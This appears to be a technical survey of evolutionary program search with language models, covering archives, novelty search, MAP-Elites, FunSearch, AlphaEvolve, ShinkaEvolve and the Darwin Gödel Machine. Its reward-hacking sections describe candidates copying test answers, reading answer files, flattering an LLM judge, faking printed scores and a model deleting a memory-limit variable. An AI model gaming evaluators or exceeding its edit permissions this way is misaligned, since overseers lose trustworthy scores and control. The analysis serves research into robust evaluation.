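# Open-ended evolutionary search with language models: archives, diversity and reward hacking

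## Evolutionary search, archives and evaluators: the basic ideas

An evolutionary algorithm searches for good solutions to a problem by loosely imitating natural selection. It makes altered copies of existing solutions, scores each copy, and makes further copies mostly from those that scored well. Engineers have used such algorithms since the 1960s on designs, timetables and, later, computer programs. For most of that time, the alterations were random. The algorithm flipped a bit, changed a number slightly or swapped two pieces of code, and many of the results did not work at all. A large language model can alter programs less randomly, because it can read a program and write a coherent variation. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, describe language models as general mutation operators, meaning that they can produce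 variations on almost any example.

The results of such a search also depend on its archive and its evaluator. The archive stores earlier candidates, which may serve as the search's next starting point. The evaluator scores candidates and can be a set of tests, a simulator, a classifier or another language model. An archive lets a search return to an idea that looked poor at first. But an evaluator can give a high score to a candidate that does not deserve it, and then the archive stores that candidate too.

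### One cycle of the search

Take a depot that sorts parcels into eight chutes, one for each delivery round. A short program reads the label on a parcel and returns the number of a chute. The depot has kept the labels of 100 old parcels, with the right chute for each, and a program's score is the number of these that it gets right. The first version goes by the opening characters of the postcode and scores 70. (The depot and all its figures are invented.)

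The search begins by choosing a parent, the candidate to modify. At the start there is only one candidate. The search then gives a language model the parent's source code, a description of the task and perhaps a list of the parcels the parent got wrong, and prompts it to write an improved version, called the child. The evaluator runs the child on the 100 parcels, and it might get 74 of them right. Finally, the search decides whether to store the child so that it can become a parent later. Researchers in evolutionary computation call the score fitness and the alteration mutation. A candidate's lineage is the chain of parents and children that led to it.

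*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) divides the loop of systems such as AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-search system, into much the same stages: parent selection, prompt construction, the model call, evaluation and storage. The loop runs hundreds or thousands of times.

The simplest systems take the new code from a single model reply, while others give the parent program to a coding agent. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) defines a coding agent as a single system, implemented as a code repository and powered by pretrained models with fixed weights, that can read, write and execute code. Given the parcel program, such an agent can run the tests, look at the misrouted parcels, try a repair and rerun the tests before submitting anything.

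The code, prompts and tools around the model make up the agent's harness. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, call this the scaffold and write an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's parameters and Σ is the prompts, memory, tools and control logic. A search can change Σ without changing θ, which is usually faster than retraining and easier to undo. Because Σ is largely software, a coding agent can edit its own Σ. In Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine, a parent coding agent creates a child coding agent by changing its own code.

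Ishibashi and colleagues use "harness" more broadly, to mean all the machinery of the search, including the evaluation pipeline. A search that is allowed to rewrite the harness in this broad sense can also rewrite its own scoring, whereas in the narrow sense the evaluator is not part of what the search modifies.

### Local optima and deceptive problems

Suppose the depot's search keeps only its best program and always starts from it. After a few dozen rounds, that program is a list of forty postcode rules and scores 82. Every new rule corrects the route of one parcel but misroutes another. The search has reached a local optimum, where no small change improves the program even though better programs exist.

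One of those better programs drops the rules and looks up the street and house number in the depot's route table. The language model does propose this at some point, but its first attempt mishandles abbreviated street names and missing house numbers. It scores 61, so the search discards it and keeps the current program, which scores 82. Expanding the abbreviations would have raised the new program's score to 79, and then falling back on the postcode where the house number is missing would have raised it to 97. A search that keeps only the best candidate cannot make these improvements one edit at a time, because the programs at 61 and 79 both score below the one it already has. The 61-point program is a stepping stone, a candidate that is not among the best now but can lead to a better one later.

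Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that the trouble comes from the score itself, because an objective function does not necessarily reward the stepping stones that lead to the objective. Their example is the woven finger trap, where pulling the fingers directly apart fails and pushing them together works, even though it looks like a step backwards. They call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the desired objective in a reasonable amount of time, because following the score is unlikely to uncover a path to it. In the depot, the score favours an ever longer list of rules, but reaching the good solution means shortening the list.

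This definition is deliberately loose. Under David Goldberg's original, narrower definition from 1987, a problem was deceptive if combining small building blocks of a solution did not lead to the best solution overall. Lehman and Stanley also note that researchers disagreed about how much deception matters. Some thought the field had made too much of it, while another concluded that only problems with some deception are challenging. There is no general way to know how much it matters for a given problem without running the search.

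Whether a program is a local optimum depends on how much a single modification can change. An algorithm that changes one character at a time will get stuck almost everywhere. A language-model coding agent that tests its lookup program, and fixes both the abbreviated street names and the missing house numbers before submitting it, may go from 82 to 97 in one step. The program at 82 is then not a local optimum for the depot's search. Some searches with language models may therefore not need an archive, or may need it less than searches with random mutation did.

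Where the trap is real, the remedy is to keep the 61-point program and sometimes choose it as a parent, because a stored program that is never selected does not affect the search. There are many ways to do this. Novelty search, Lehman and Stanley's own proposal, ignores the score and rewards behaviour that has not appeared before in the search. Quality-diversity methods look for good candidates of many different kinds. MAP-Elites, the best known of these methods, sorts candidates into the cells of a grid and keeps the best in each cell. In the depot, a rule-based program and a lookup program would fall into different cells and would not compete. The island model splits the candidates into subpopulations that evolve separately and occasionally exchange their best members. Ishibashi and colleagues say it guards against premature convergence, in which the search keeps choosing one early high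 scorer as the only parent.

Each test run on a descendant of the 61-point program leaves one fewer for the leader's descendants, and most low scorers are just bad programs.

### What "open-ended" means

Authors who build archive-based systems often call them open-ended, a word with an exact meaning that many of the systems do not meet. Hughes and colleagues define a system as open-ended, from the perspective of an observer, if and only if the sequence of artifacts it produces is both novel and learnable. An artifact can be anything the system puts out, such as a program, a design or a way of playing a game. The observer studies the artifacts up to time t and predicts one that appears at a later time T. Write ℓ(t, T) for the error of that prediction and E for its expected value. The two conditions are then:

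- Novelty: for every t and every T > t there is a later T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. However much the observer has seen, something harder to predict is still to come.
- Learnability: for all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. An observer who has seen more of the history predicts any given later artifact better.

Hughes and colleagues use the example of a television set to show that neither novelty nor learnability is enough alone. A screen of random noise is learnable, since the observer soon knows the distribution of the dots, but after that nothing new appears. If someone keeps switching the set to a new, arbitrary distribution, there is always something new, but earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. The definition also depends on the observer. A mouse could find a series of aircraft designs novel but learn nothing from them, and an alien engineer who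 knew far more about flight might find nothing new in them, while a student of aerospace engineering would find them both novel and learnable. The time span matters too, since a system may be open-ended over a month but not over a longer period.

Optimization towards a fixed target differs from open-ended search. The depot's score cannot exceed 100, so once a program sorts all the test parcels correctly, the search has nothing left to select for, and an observer has little reason to expect programs harder to predict than those already seen. But a search with a fixed goal can still be open-ended. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as open-ended although it only ever tried to win at Go. It learned by playing against itself, so its opponent improved whenever it did. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes open-endedness more strictly, as continual invention "without a fixed objective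 or predefined end", and AlphaGo is hard to count as open-ended under that description.

Most systems called "open-ended" still select on a fixed benchmark or scoring function. The Darwin Gödel Machine selects parents by their results on a fixed set of programming tasks. Its exploration is open in the sense that any agent in the archive can become a parent, but Zhang and colleagues contrast its single objective with "true open-ended processes", in which the tasks would evolve too. *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (2026) uses the term even more loosely, applying it to optimization tasks. "Archive-based" would describe most of these systems more exactly.

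### Reward hacking

A program can also raise a fixed score without doing what the score was meant to measure. This is called reward hacking, though some authors say specification gaming or objective hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two broad forms, with a fuzzy border between them. In the first, the score is flawed. If forty of the depot's 100 test parcels belong in chute 3, a program can gain points by sending every doubtful parcel there, without breaking any rule. In the second, the score may be reasonable, but the program exploits a gap in its surroundings, for example by opening a file of right answers stored in its own folder. A flawed score is usually replaced with a better one, and a gap is usually closed with a bug fix or a restriction.

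The formal definitions of reward hacking come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) uses the term for cases where optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy score can never lower the expected true reward. Over the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random, two rewards that rank policies differently can meet this condition only if one of them is constant and so gives no guidance. Non-trivial unhackable pairs do exist over finite sets of policies, so the result does not show that every test suite can be hacked, but it does mean that a score is not guaranteed to be unhackable just because it looks sensible.

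*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic problem. A system is reward hacking if it optimizes a proxy that normally correlates with the true reward and ends up with less true reward than the base policy. Suppose a child program contains a copy of the 100 test answers and sorts all other parcels exactly as its parent did. It scores 100 and the depot is no worse off, so with the parent as the baseline this is not reward hacking. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), which deals with language-model search in computer-systems research, counts any solution that exploits loopholes to maximize its score without solving the problem, so the child program is reward hacking by that definition.

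The looser standard suits evolutionary search better, because a child with an undeserved score of 100 is likely to be chosen as a parent repeatedly, which harms the search itself. A held-out test, on parcels not used for modification or selection, would show that the score was undeserved.

### Who assigns the score

How easily a search can go wrong in this way depends a good deal on where the score comes from and what the candidate can access or change.

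The safest arrangement is an external evaluator that the candidate cannot alter. The depot would run each program on a separate machine, compare the answers there and send back a number. *Evo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of whether language models can improve agent harnesses, uses a similar arrangement. The agent that modifies the harness may read validation results, including the expected answers, but can write only to the harness and its own workbench. The scorers and the rules for adding up scores stay on the host's side. An agent that can read the expected answers could still copy them into the harness, and moving the evaluator to a separate machine does not correct a flawed score.

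An LLM judge, a language model used as the evaluator, is the natural choice when no test can measure the goal, for instance if the depot wants code that is easy to maintain. But the judge's input includes the candidate's own text, so a candidate can influence its score without access to the judge's code. For example, adding a comment with the claim that the parcel program handles every unusual label thoroughly may raise the score without changing how the program sorts parcels.

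An evaluator is weakest when it depends on code or logs that the candidate can change. For example, the parcel program might print "98 of 100 correct" at the end of each run, and the scorer might simply read that line. Real systems easily come close to this because a coding agent usually works in a folder that holds more than the code it should improve. In the system of Ishibashi and colleagues, the search starts from a branch that contains both the algorithm and the evaluation code. *Let the Barbarians In* describes a model that was allowed to rewrite whole files and deleted the variable that limited graphics-processor memory. It could not have done this if its edits had been confined to a marked block. *Progress over Points* (2025) lets candidates modify any part of a training program, so its environment inserts its own data selection and its own loss function, the formula that measures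 the model's error, when the evaluation runs.

A self-evaluated improvement is a change accepted on a score that comes from the system itself, from a similar model, or from code that the candidate can influence. An evaluator that the candidate can alter therefore counts as self-evaluation, even if people wrote all the original tests. An LLM judge counts when it is the same model that writes the candidates, or a close relative of it. A judge built on an unrelated model is a borderline case, because it may not miss the same errors as the model that writes the candidates, but it still bases its score on the candidate's own text. Scores from an external evaluator that the candidate cannot influence do not count, even if the system is self-improving in the sense of Ren and colleagues, who require only that an agent make lasting changes to itself using signals from its own activity.

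## Archives and diversity from novelty search to AlphaEvolve, 2008 to 2025

An archive that kept every candidate would soon consist mostly of bad programs. The score does not help identify the stepping stones among them, since a promising lookup program and a broken list of rules can both score 61. Most researchers have therefore kept candidates that differ from those already in the archive. They have not agreed on what counts as a difference, and their choice strongly affects which candidates are kept.

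### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, dropped the score from selection altogether. Their algorithm, novelty search, describes each candidate by its behaviour: a few numbers that record what the candidate did, whatever its code or neural network looks like. It then favours parents whose behaviour lies far from behaviour the search has already seen. The measure of this is the candidate's sparseness,

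ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)],

where x is the candidate's behaviour, μ₁ to μₖ are its k nearest neighbours in the archive and the current population, and dist is a distance that the researcher chooses to suit the problem. Suppose behaviour is a single number, earlier candidates lie at 1, 2, 4 and 9, and k is 2. A new candidate at 3 has neighbours at 2 and 4, so its sparseness is 1. A candidate at 14 has neighbours at 9 and 4, at distances of 5 and 10, so its sparseness is 7.5.

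A candidate enters the archive permanently if its sparseness exceeds a threshold, ρ_min. In the 2008 experiments, k was 15 and the threshold started at 3.0. The algorithm lowered the threshold by 5% whenever 2,500 evaluations passed without a new entry, and raised it by 20% when more than four candidates entered in that time. Every evaluated candidate also had a 0.1% chance of entry regardless of its novelty.

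Parents come from the current population of 250, so this archive mainly records where the search has been. Without such a record, a population can move back and forth between regions while the same behaviours keep counting as new. *BR-NS* (2021) warns that this cycling can still happen in high-dimensional behaviour spaces if the archive is too small.

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on a simulated robot that has 400 time steps to get from one point in a maze to another. A small neural network steers the robot. NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm, varies these networks, starting with simple ones and gradually adding neurons and connections. Some dead ends in the maze lead close to the goal, so a robot stuck in one scores better on distance to the goal than a robot on the right path with far to go. Three versions of the search differed only in how they scored robots: by how near the goal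 they ended, by how few robots had ended in the same area before, or at random. Each version ran 40 times per maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run.

| Selection by | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Chance | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

Even on the medium maze, novelty search was about three times faster than search that rewarded closeness to the goal, averaging 18,274 evaluations against 56,334. On the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal was no better than rewarding nothing.

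The choice of behaviour gave novelty search a hint, since the behaviour was the robot's final position and the task was to reach a position, but a fairly coarse hint was enough. Lehman and Stanley tested this in their 2011 article by changing how they described behaviour. When they recorded the robot's position 200 times along the way, which makes a behaviour of 400 numbers, the search still solved the hard maze reliably. When they laid a four-by-four grid over the maze and recorded only the final square, the search still worked but took about three times as many evaluations. When they used the robot's distance from the goal as its behaviour, only 11 of 40 runs succeeded. That description treats a robot in a dead end and a robot on the right path as the same if both stop ten units from the goal, so the search can lose the distinction it needs.

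Novelty search also worked on a harder task, teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk. Over 50 runs, its walkers averaged 4.04 metres in 15 simulated seconds, against 2.88 metres for a search that rewarded distance. The best walker from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, and the best from the distance-based search covered 6.8 metres.

### The stepping-stone argument and its limit

Stanley and Lehman, in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, turn these results into a general argument about achievement. They treat any achievement as a search through a space of possibilities, so a painter finds a masterpiece among all possible images. The stepping stones to an ambitious goal often look nothing like it. Their best-known example comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. Stanley bred a picture of a car from another visitor's picture of an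 alien face, whose eyes became the wheels. Someone trying to make a car would not have started from the face. Woolley and Stanley, in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, ask whether merely setting an objective exacts "a subtle price".

The argument supports keeping candidates that do not resemble the goal. It is much weaker support for the idea that searching for novelty will reach a particular goal with a practical amount of effort. Tracing the car's history backwards shows only the steps that led to it, and Picbreeder's visitors chose pictures that interested them, not just pictures that were novel.

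Lehman and Stanley themselves found a limit of novelty search when they removed two outer walls from the hard maze, which let a robot drive off into the empty space around it. Novelty search solved this maze in 5 of 100 runs, and the search that rewarded closeness to the goal solved it in 2, which was not a significant difference. Outside the maze, a robot can always reach a new place to stop without learning to navigate corridors. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) says that novelty search "becomes lost in unrestricted domains".

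The failure is more likely to have happened because pointless novelty was easy to produce than because of the number of dimensions, since the 400-number description caused no trouble in the walled maze. Programs resemble the open field more than the walled maze, because there are endless ways to write a program that does nothing useful. Later methods use the score again in some form.

### MAP-Elites

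Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, kept the interest in difference but let candidates compete on score within their own kind. The researcher chooses a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides each into ranges. The combinations form the cells of a grid, and the grid is the archive. The algorithm, MAP-Elites, then works as follows:

1. Create a number of random candidates, measure the score and features of each, and put each in its cell. If several belong in one cell, keep the best.
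2. Pick a filled cell at random, each with the same probability, and make an altered copy of the candidate in it.
3. Measure the copy's score and features, which determine its cell.
4. If that cell is empty, store the copy. If the cell holds a candidate with a lower score, replace it. Otherwise discard the copy.
5. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

In the parcel depot example, the programs could have two features, the number of postcode rules they contain and the number of parcels for which they consult the route table. Dividing each feature into three ranges gives a grid of nine cells. The search starts with only the original program, which has eight rules, never consults the table and scores 70. A child with 15 rules scores 74 and goes into the empty cell below. Another child, with 18 rules, belongs in the same cell but scores only 72, so the algorithm discards it. Some rounds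 later, a program with 40 rules scores 82. The model then proposes the lookup program, which has no postcode rules, consults the table for every parcel and scores 61.

| Postcode rules | Table never used | Table used for up to half the parcels | Table used for most parcels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 70 | empty | 61 |
| 10 to 29 | 74 | empty | empty |
| 30 or more | 82 | empty | empty |

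The lookup program has the lowest score on the grid, lower even than the program the algorithm discarded at 72, but it stays because its cell was empty. Four cells are filled, so it has a one in four chance of being the next parent. If its child expands abbreviated street names and scores 79, the child replaces it in the same cell. A grandchild that uses a dozen postcode rules when the house number is missing might then score 97 and go in the middle row.

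All this depends on the second feature. If the depot had sorted programs only by their number of rules, the lookup program would have shared a cell with the original program and been discarded, because it scored 61 and the original scored 70.

Mouret and Clune's main experiment evolved small neural networks to recognise patterns on an artificial retina of eight pixels. The features were a network's total connection cost and its modularity, meaning how far it divides into separate parts. Over 20 runs each, MAP-Elites beat a conventional evolutionary algorithm, random sampling and a variant of novelty search in which neighbours compete on score. As one would expect, it filled more cells, and with better networks. It also found the best single network, even though the conventional algorithm optimised only for that. Mouret and Clune attributed this to deception in the retina problem. They also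 called their paper a preliminary draft and said they would repeat all the experiments.

Their ancestry data are evidence about the role of stepping stones. Most networks on the final map had parents fairly close by, and none in the sample had a parent more than halfway across the map. But the full lineages of four randomly chosen networks passed through many different regions. A search confined to the region where a network ended up might never have found it.

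### Language models as the source of variation

*Evolution through Large Models* (2022), or ELM, left MAP-Elites almost unchanged but replaced the random alterations used in these earlier experiments with edits proposed by a language model. The candidates were Python programs that built Sodaracers, simulated creatures made of joints and muscles that move over a terrain. The language model was a diff model, trained on programmers' recorded changes to code to propose an edit to a given program. The features were height, width and mass, each divided into 12 ranges, so the grid had 1,728 cells. The search began with a single program written by hand.

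If every cell in a grid of that size were full, even-handed selection would make any given candidate a parent only once in 1,728 rounds on average. That was acceptable for ELM because its first stage was meant to produce a large, varied collection of working creatures on flat ground, as training data for another model. It would suit the depot less well, because the depot needs only one good program.

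*Language Model Crossover* (2023) showed that the model needs no special training on edits. The search puts several existing programs into a prompt, and the model writes another that tends to combine their features. With only one program in the prompt, the same procedure acts as mutation. In the Sodarace world, a model with six billion parameters produced a valid creature about 30% of the time. It also filled more archive cells, with better creatures, than smaller models in the same family, so the variety in an archive depends on the model as well as the selection rule.

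Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search*, give a reason to combine parents. A model that writes a solution from beginning to end mostly produces text to which it assigns fairly high probability. Splicing parts of separate attempts can produce candidates that the model would almost never write in one go. They offer this as motivation, under stated assumptions, and do not claim that these unusual candidates are good.

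### FunSearch: islands and score profiles

In 2023, Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the approach to mathematics with FunSearch. The user writes most of a program and leaves one function for the language model to rewrite. An evaluator runs the program on several test inputs, such as the same puzzle in several sizes, and records a score for each.

FunSearch divides its archive into islands that start from the same program and then evolve separately. Within each island, it clusters programs by score profile, the list of their scores on the test inputs, so programs with identical scores share a cluster even if their code differs. To build a prompt, FunSearch picks an island at random, then picks two clusters, favoring high scores, and takes one program from each, favoring short ones. The model receives the two programs in order of score and writes the next version.

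Every four hours, FunSearch clears the half of its islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. This stops the search from spending half its budget on unpromising islands, but it can also destroy stepping stones. If one of the depot's islands held only lookup programs, and its best had reached 61 at the time of the reset, all of that island's programs would be lost. Islands protect a slowly improving approach better when it has longer to develop before the next reset.

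FunSearch's best-known result is a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions. The largest known before it had 496. A cap set is a collection of points, in a grid with three values per dimension, in which no three points lie on a line. Anyone can verify the result by checking the points, without relying on the search's own report.

### Language models as judges of interest and difference

Physical features such as height and mass are easy to measure, but a researcher who wants varied stories, or varied tasks for a robot to learn, has no such numbers. Two projects in 2023 used a language model to judge the variety instead.

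OMNI, by Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, chooses training tasks for an agent that learns by trial and error. It looks for tasks on which the agent is currently making progress, but that measure alone would allow endless learnable, dull variants, such as collecting two pieces of wood, then three, then four. OMNI therefore also gives a language model the list of tasks the agent already does well and has it predict which of the others people would find interestingly new. The open field around the maze posed the same problem, and OMNI uses the language model to limit the search as walls would have done there.

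Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback, by Bradley, Dai and colleagues, applies MAP-Elites to short texts such as opinion pieces, stories and poems. One language model call generates a variation on a stored text, another rates its quality, and a third places it on a diversity scale, such as negative to positive tone. The grid otherwise works as in standard MAP-Elites. Because the model's ratings decide which cell a text enters and whether it stays there, a rating error can fill a cell with a text that does not belong in it.

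### A fixed agent that writes new agents

Automated Design of Agentic Systems (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) instead fills the archive with agents, which are pieces of code that determine how to prompt a language model, how often to call it and how to combine its answers. The archive starts with known designs, such as step-by-step reasoning and self-criticism. A meta-agent, which is a prompted language model, reads the archived agents and their scores and writes a new agent meant to be interestingly different from them. The meta-agent checks its proposal for novelty and mistakes, then the evaluator tests the new agent on validation problems, and the agent joins the archive with its score.

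The meta-agent receives the earlier agents together and can borrow from several of them, so there is no parent selection in the usual sense. There is also no grid, and only the model's own assessment of what would be new keeps the archive varied. On held-out problems, the discovered agents beat hand-designed ones by 13.6 points on a reading-comprehension benchmark and by 14.4 percentage points on a mathematics benchmark.

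The meta-agent stays the same throughout. Agents in the archive may get better at mathematics, but none of them takes over designing agents. In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026) observe that the agent in ELM and OMNI likewise does not rewrite the mechanism by which it improves.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, extends FunSearch from single functions to whole programs in any language. The user supplies a starting program, marks the blocks that the model may change, and provides an evaluator. The system then modifies and scores programs in the usual cycle. Its archive is called the program database, and each prompt contains a parent program and some others from this database, with their scores.

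Novikov and colleagues said the database combines ideas from MAP-Elites and island models but gave few details, so outsiders have had to supply them. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the database balances the evaluator's score against diversity in properties of the code such as length and complexity, and only correct, high-ranking programs return to it. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes a database with a maximum size. As new programs arrive, it ranks its programs by measures such as score or diversity and deletes some when it is full. A weak program could therefore enter the database and be deleted before the search used it as a parent.

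The result that drew the most attention was a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes when applied twice. As with the cap set, others could check the answer independently of the search. Not every use of the system allows such a check, and some users have reported programs that exploited the evaluator.

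### ShinkaEvolve

AlphaEvolve's code was not public, and searches of its kind typically needed thousands of evaluations. In September 2025, *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) introduced an open-source system designed to need far fewer. It also uses islands, all started from the same initial program. Programs occasionally migrate between islands, but the best program on each island stays there so that one successful design does not take over everywhere. For each new child, the system picks an island at random and then a parent on it. The prompt also includes other programs as inspiration, some top-ranked and some chosen at random.

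ShinkaEvolve offers several ways to choose the parent. One ranks the programs by score and gives the program of rank r a probability proportional to r^(−α). At α = 0 every program is equally likely, and as α grows the rule approaches hill climbing, in which the best program is always the parent. Another way multiplies two numbers for each program:

- performance, s = σ(λ · (F − m)), where F is the program's score, m is the median score, λ is a setting, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1;
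- novelty, h = 1/(1 + N), where N is the number of children the program already has.

The probability of selection is then proportional to s · h. Novelty here depends only on how often the search has tried a program before, not on the program's behaviour or code.

The four programs on the depot's grid, for example, score 61, 70, 74 and 82, with a median of 72. Suppose λ is 0.1, the leader at 82 has nine children, the programs at 70 and 74 have four each, and the lookup program at 61 has none. The lookup program's performance value is 0.25, against 0.73 for the leader, but the leader's nine children cut its weight to a tenth. The lookup program therefore has a 48% chance of being the next parent, and the leader has 14%. If the first attempt to improve the lookup program fails, its chance drops to about 31%.

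With λ at 1 instead of 0.1, however, the lookup program would have a chance of about one in 18,000 of being chosen as a parent. It would stay in the archive but almost certainly never have a child. A single setting can determine whether an archive of stepping stones is useful, and the right value depends on how widely the scores are spread.

ShinkaEvolve also tries to avoid evaluating near-duplicate programs. Before it runs a child program, it converts the editable part of the code into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and compares this with the embeddings of other programs on the island. If the highest similarity exceeds a threshold, such as 0.95, a language model judges whether the child differs in a meaningful way. If it doesn't, ShinkaEvolve skips the evaluation, which saves the most when each evaluation takes a lot of compute.

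Another mechanism divides the writing among several language models. It gives more work to models whose recent edits have improved on the parent programs, with extra weight on large improvements.

Lange and colleagues' headline result is on packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii, where ShinkaEvolve passed AlphaEvolve's published solution within 150 evaluations. The winning program places the circles in a spiral, adjusts them with a standard optimizer, and occasionally perturbs the arrangement to escape a local optimum. The small number of evaluations is more notable than the score, which has little room left to improve. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes another open-source system of this type, lists 2.63586 for AlphaEvolve on this problem and 2.63598 for both ThetaEvolve and CodeEvolve's best run, a gain of about 0.005%.

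### Tests of the separate parts

A record set by a complete system does not show whether its archive contributed, because the model, the prompt and the evaluator may account for most of the success. An ablation removes one part and repeats the run. Novikov and colleagues ran several on AlphaEvolve, using matrix multiplication and a problem about packing spheres. Results got worse without evolution, when the model always started from the initial program, and also without the extra context in the prompt or with only a small model. The first result is good evidence that building on earlier programs helps. None of the ablations compared a varied archive with a search that keeps only its latest best program, so they leave open whether the archive does better.

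CodeEvolve's ablations come closer. They cover AlphaEvolve's benchmark problems and use Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small open model. In packing 32 circles, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's score. With 26 circles, a naive baseline matched the full system but needed more than twice as many evaluations. Some configurations with two or three inspiration programs in the prompt beat AlphaEvolve, but none without them did. Further runs showed that MAP-Elites and the pattern of migration between islands were also key factors.

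These results favour diversity, but they test CodeEvolve's versions of the components, which may behave differently from AlphaEvolve's. Success also meant beating a published record, so a difference in the fourth decimal place can decide whether a run succeeds or fails. The 26-circle result may be the most informative, because the archive reduced the number of evaluations needed without changing the final result.

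### What counts as different

These systems all claim to preserve diversity, but they would not keep the same programs.

Novelty search and MAP-Elites compare behaviour or other features that the researcher picks in advance. This works well when the researcher knows which features matter, but it can fail when a relevant one is missing, as happened with the lookup program. Adding more features to avoid this multiplies the number of cells to fill. Ten features with three ranges each make 59,049 cells, and most searches with language models cannot run that many evaluations.

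Comparing the text of the code, by its length or embedding, requires less knowledge of the problem. But a language model can easily change a program's names and layout without changing how it sorts any parcel. An archive that rewards such changes will fill up with paraphrases, much as novelty search filled the field outside the maze. Conversely, changing one constant can transform what a program does but hardly move its embedding. ShinkaEvolve's second check, by a language model, is meant to catch such cases.

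FunSearch's score profiles require no extra computation, because the evaluator already produces them, and they can distinguish programs with the same total score. If the depot split its 100 parcels into four batches of 25, one program might get 25, 25, 22 and 10 right and another 18, 21, 20 and 23. Both score 82, but they fail on different parcels, and a model given both might combine their strengths. However, a profile doesn't show how a program works, so a long list of rules and a lookup program with equal scores on every batch would share a cluster. If a problem has only one test input, as many optimization problems do, the profile is just the score. Lehman and Stanley tested nearly the same thing when they used distance from the goal as behaviour, and that search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs.

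A language model can judge differences that nobody has managed to quantify, such as whether a story has a new idea. Its judgement is also the hardest of these measures to check. It may change with the wording of the prompt, and it may depend more on a candidate's description of itself than on what the candidate does. OMNI and Automated Design of Agentic Systems both use a model to judge novelty but measure performance with a separate test, which limits the harm from a wrong judgement.

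None of these measures shows whether a candidate got its score legitimately. The depot program that contains a copy of the 100 test answers has no postcode rules and never uses the route table, so it falls in the same cell of the depot's grid as the original program. It replaces the original because it scores 100 and the original scores 70. No legitimate program can then displace it, because no score is higher than 100. The other methods would also tend to keep it, because its code resembles nothing else in the archive and its score profile is unique.

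## The Darwin Gödel Machine, 2025

AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve improve programs, but they don't change the system that proposes the improvements. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described a program that could rewrite every part of itself, including the part that searches for improvements, but only after proving that the change was worth making. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in May 2025, also rewrites itself, but it evaluates changes with a benchmark score instead of a proof.

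### From proof to benchmark scores

A Gödel machine starts with a routine that deals with the outside world and another, the proof searcher, that looks for changes to the machine's own code. The searcher works from axioms, which describe the hardware, the initial code, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function. Typically, utility is the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

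u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)],

where t is the present step, T is the last one and r is the reward at each step. The searcher generates pairs, each consisting of a replacement program and a proof. If a proof shows that switching to the replacement now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is, the machine switches.

If the machine keeps its current code, it will go on searching, so the utility of keeping that code already includes any better replacement it might find later. If the parcel depot's program were a Gödel machine and had found a version with one more postcode rule, it would have to prove that adopting this version now is better than continuing to search, which might turn up the lookup program. Schmidhuber concludes that every change the machine makes is globally optimal, relative to its axioms, its utility function and its resources. Such a machine would not get stuck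 in local optima, so it would not need an archive to escape them.

The original Gödel machine must ignore any improvement that it cannot prove. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements have no proof, and a real machine would also run out of time and memory. Proof would not prevent reward hacking either, because the proof concerns the utility function as written, which may not be what its designer intended.

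Zhang and colleagues argue that for practical AI systems such proofs are impossible without restrictive assumptions. For example, whether more tools help a coding agent depends on the task and on how the underlying model was trained, and a testing tool tuned for one setup may confuse the agent in another. They therefore try each change and measure the result. This makes local optima a problem again, so they keep an archive.

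It also assumes that an agent that scores higher on coding tasks is better at modifying itself. This is plausible, since modifying an agent's code is a coding task. But the benchmark only measures whether an agent can do tasks like repairing a bug in a web framework, not whether it can work out which changes would improve an agent.

### The algorithm

The main experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task consists of a reported issue and the project's code from before the fix. The agent must change the code to pass hidden tests, which check that the issue is fixed and that nothing else broke. A second experiment used Polyglot, a benchmark in six programming languages where most tasks need a solution in a single file.

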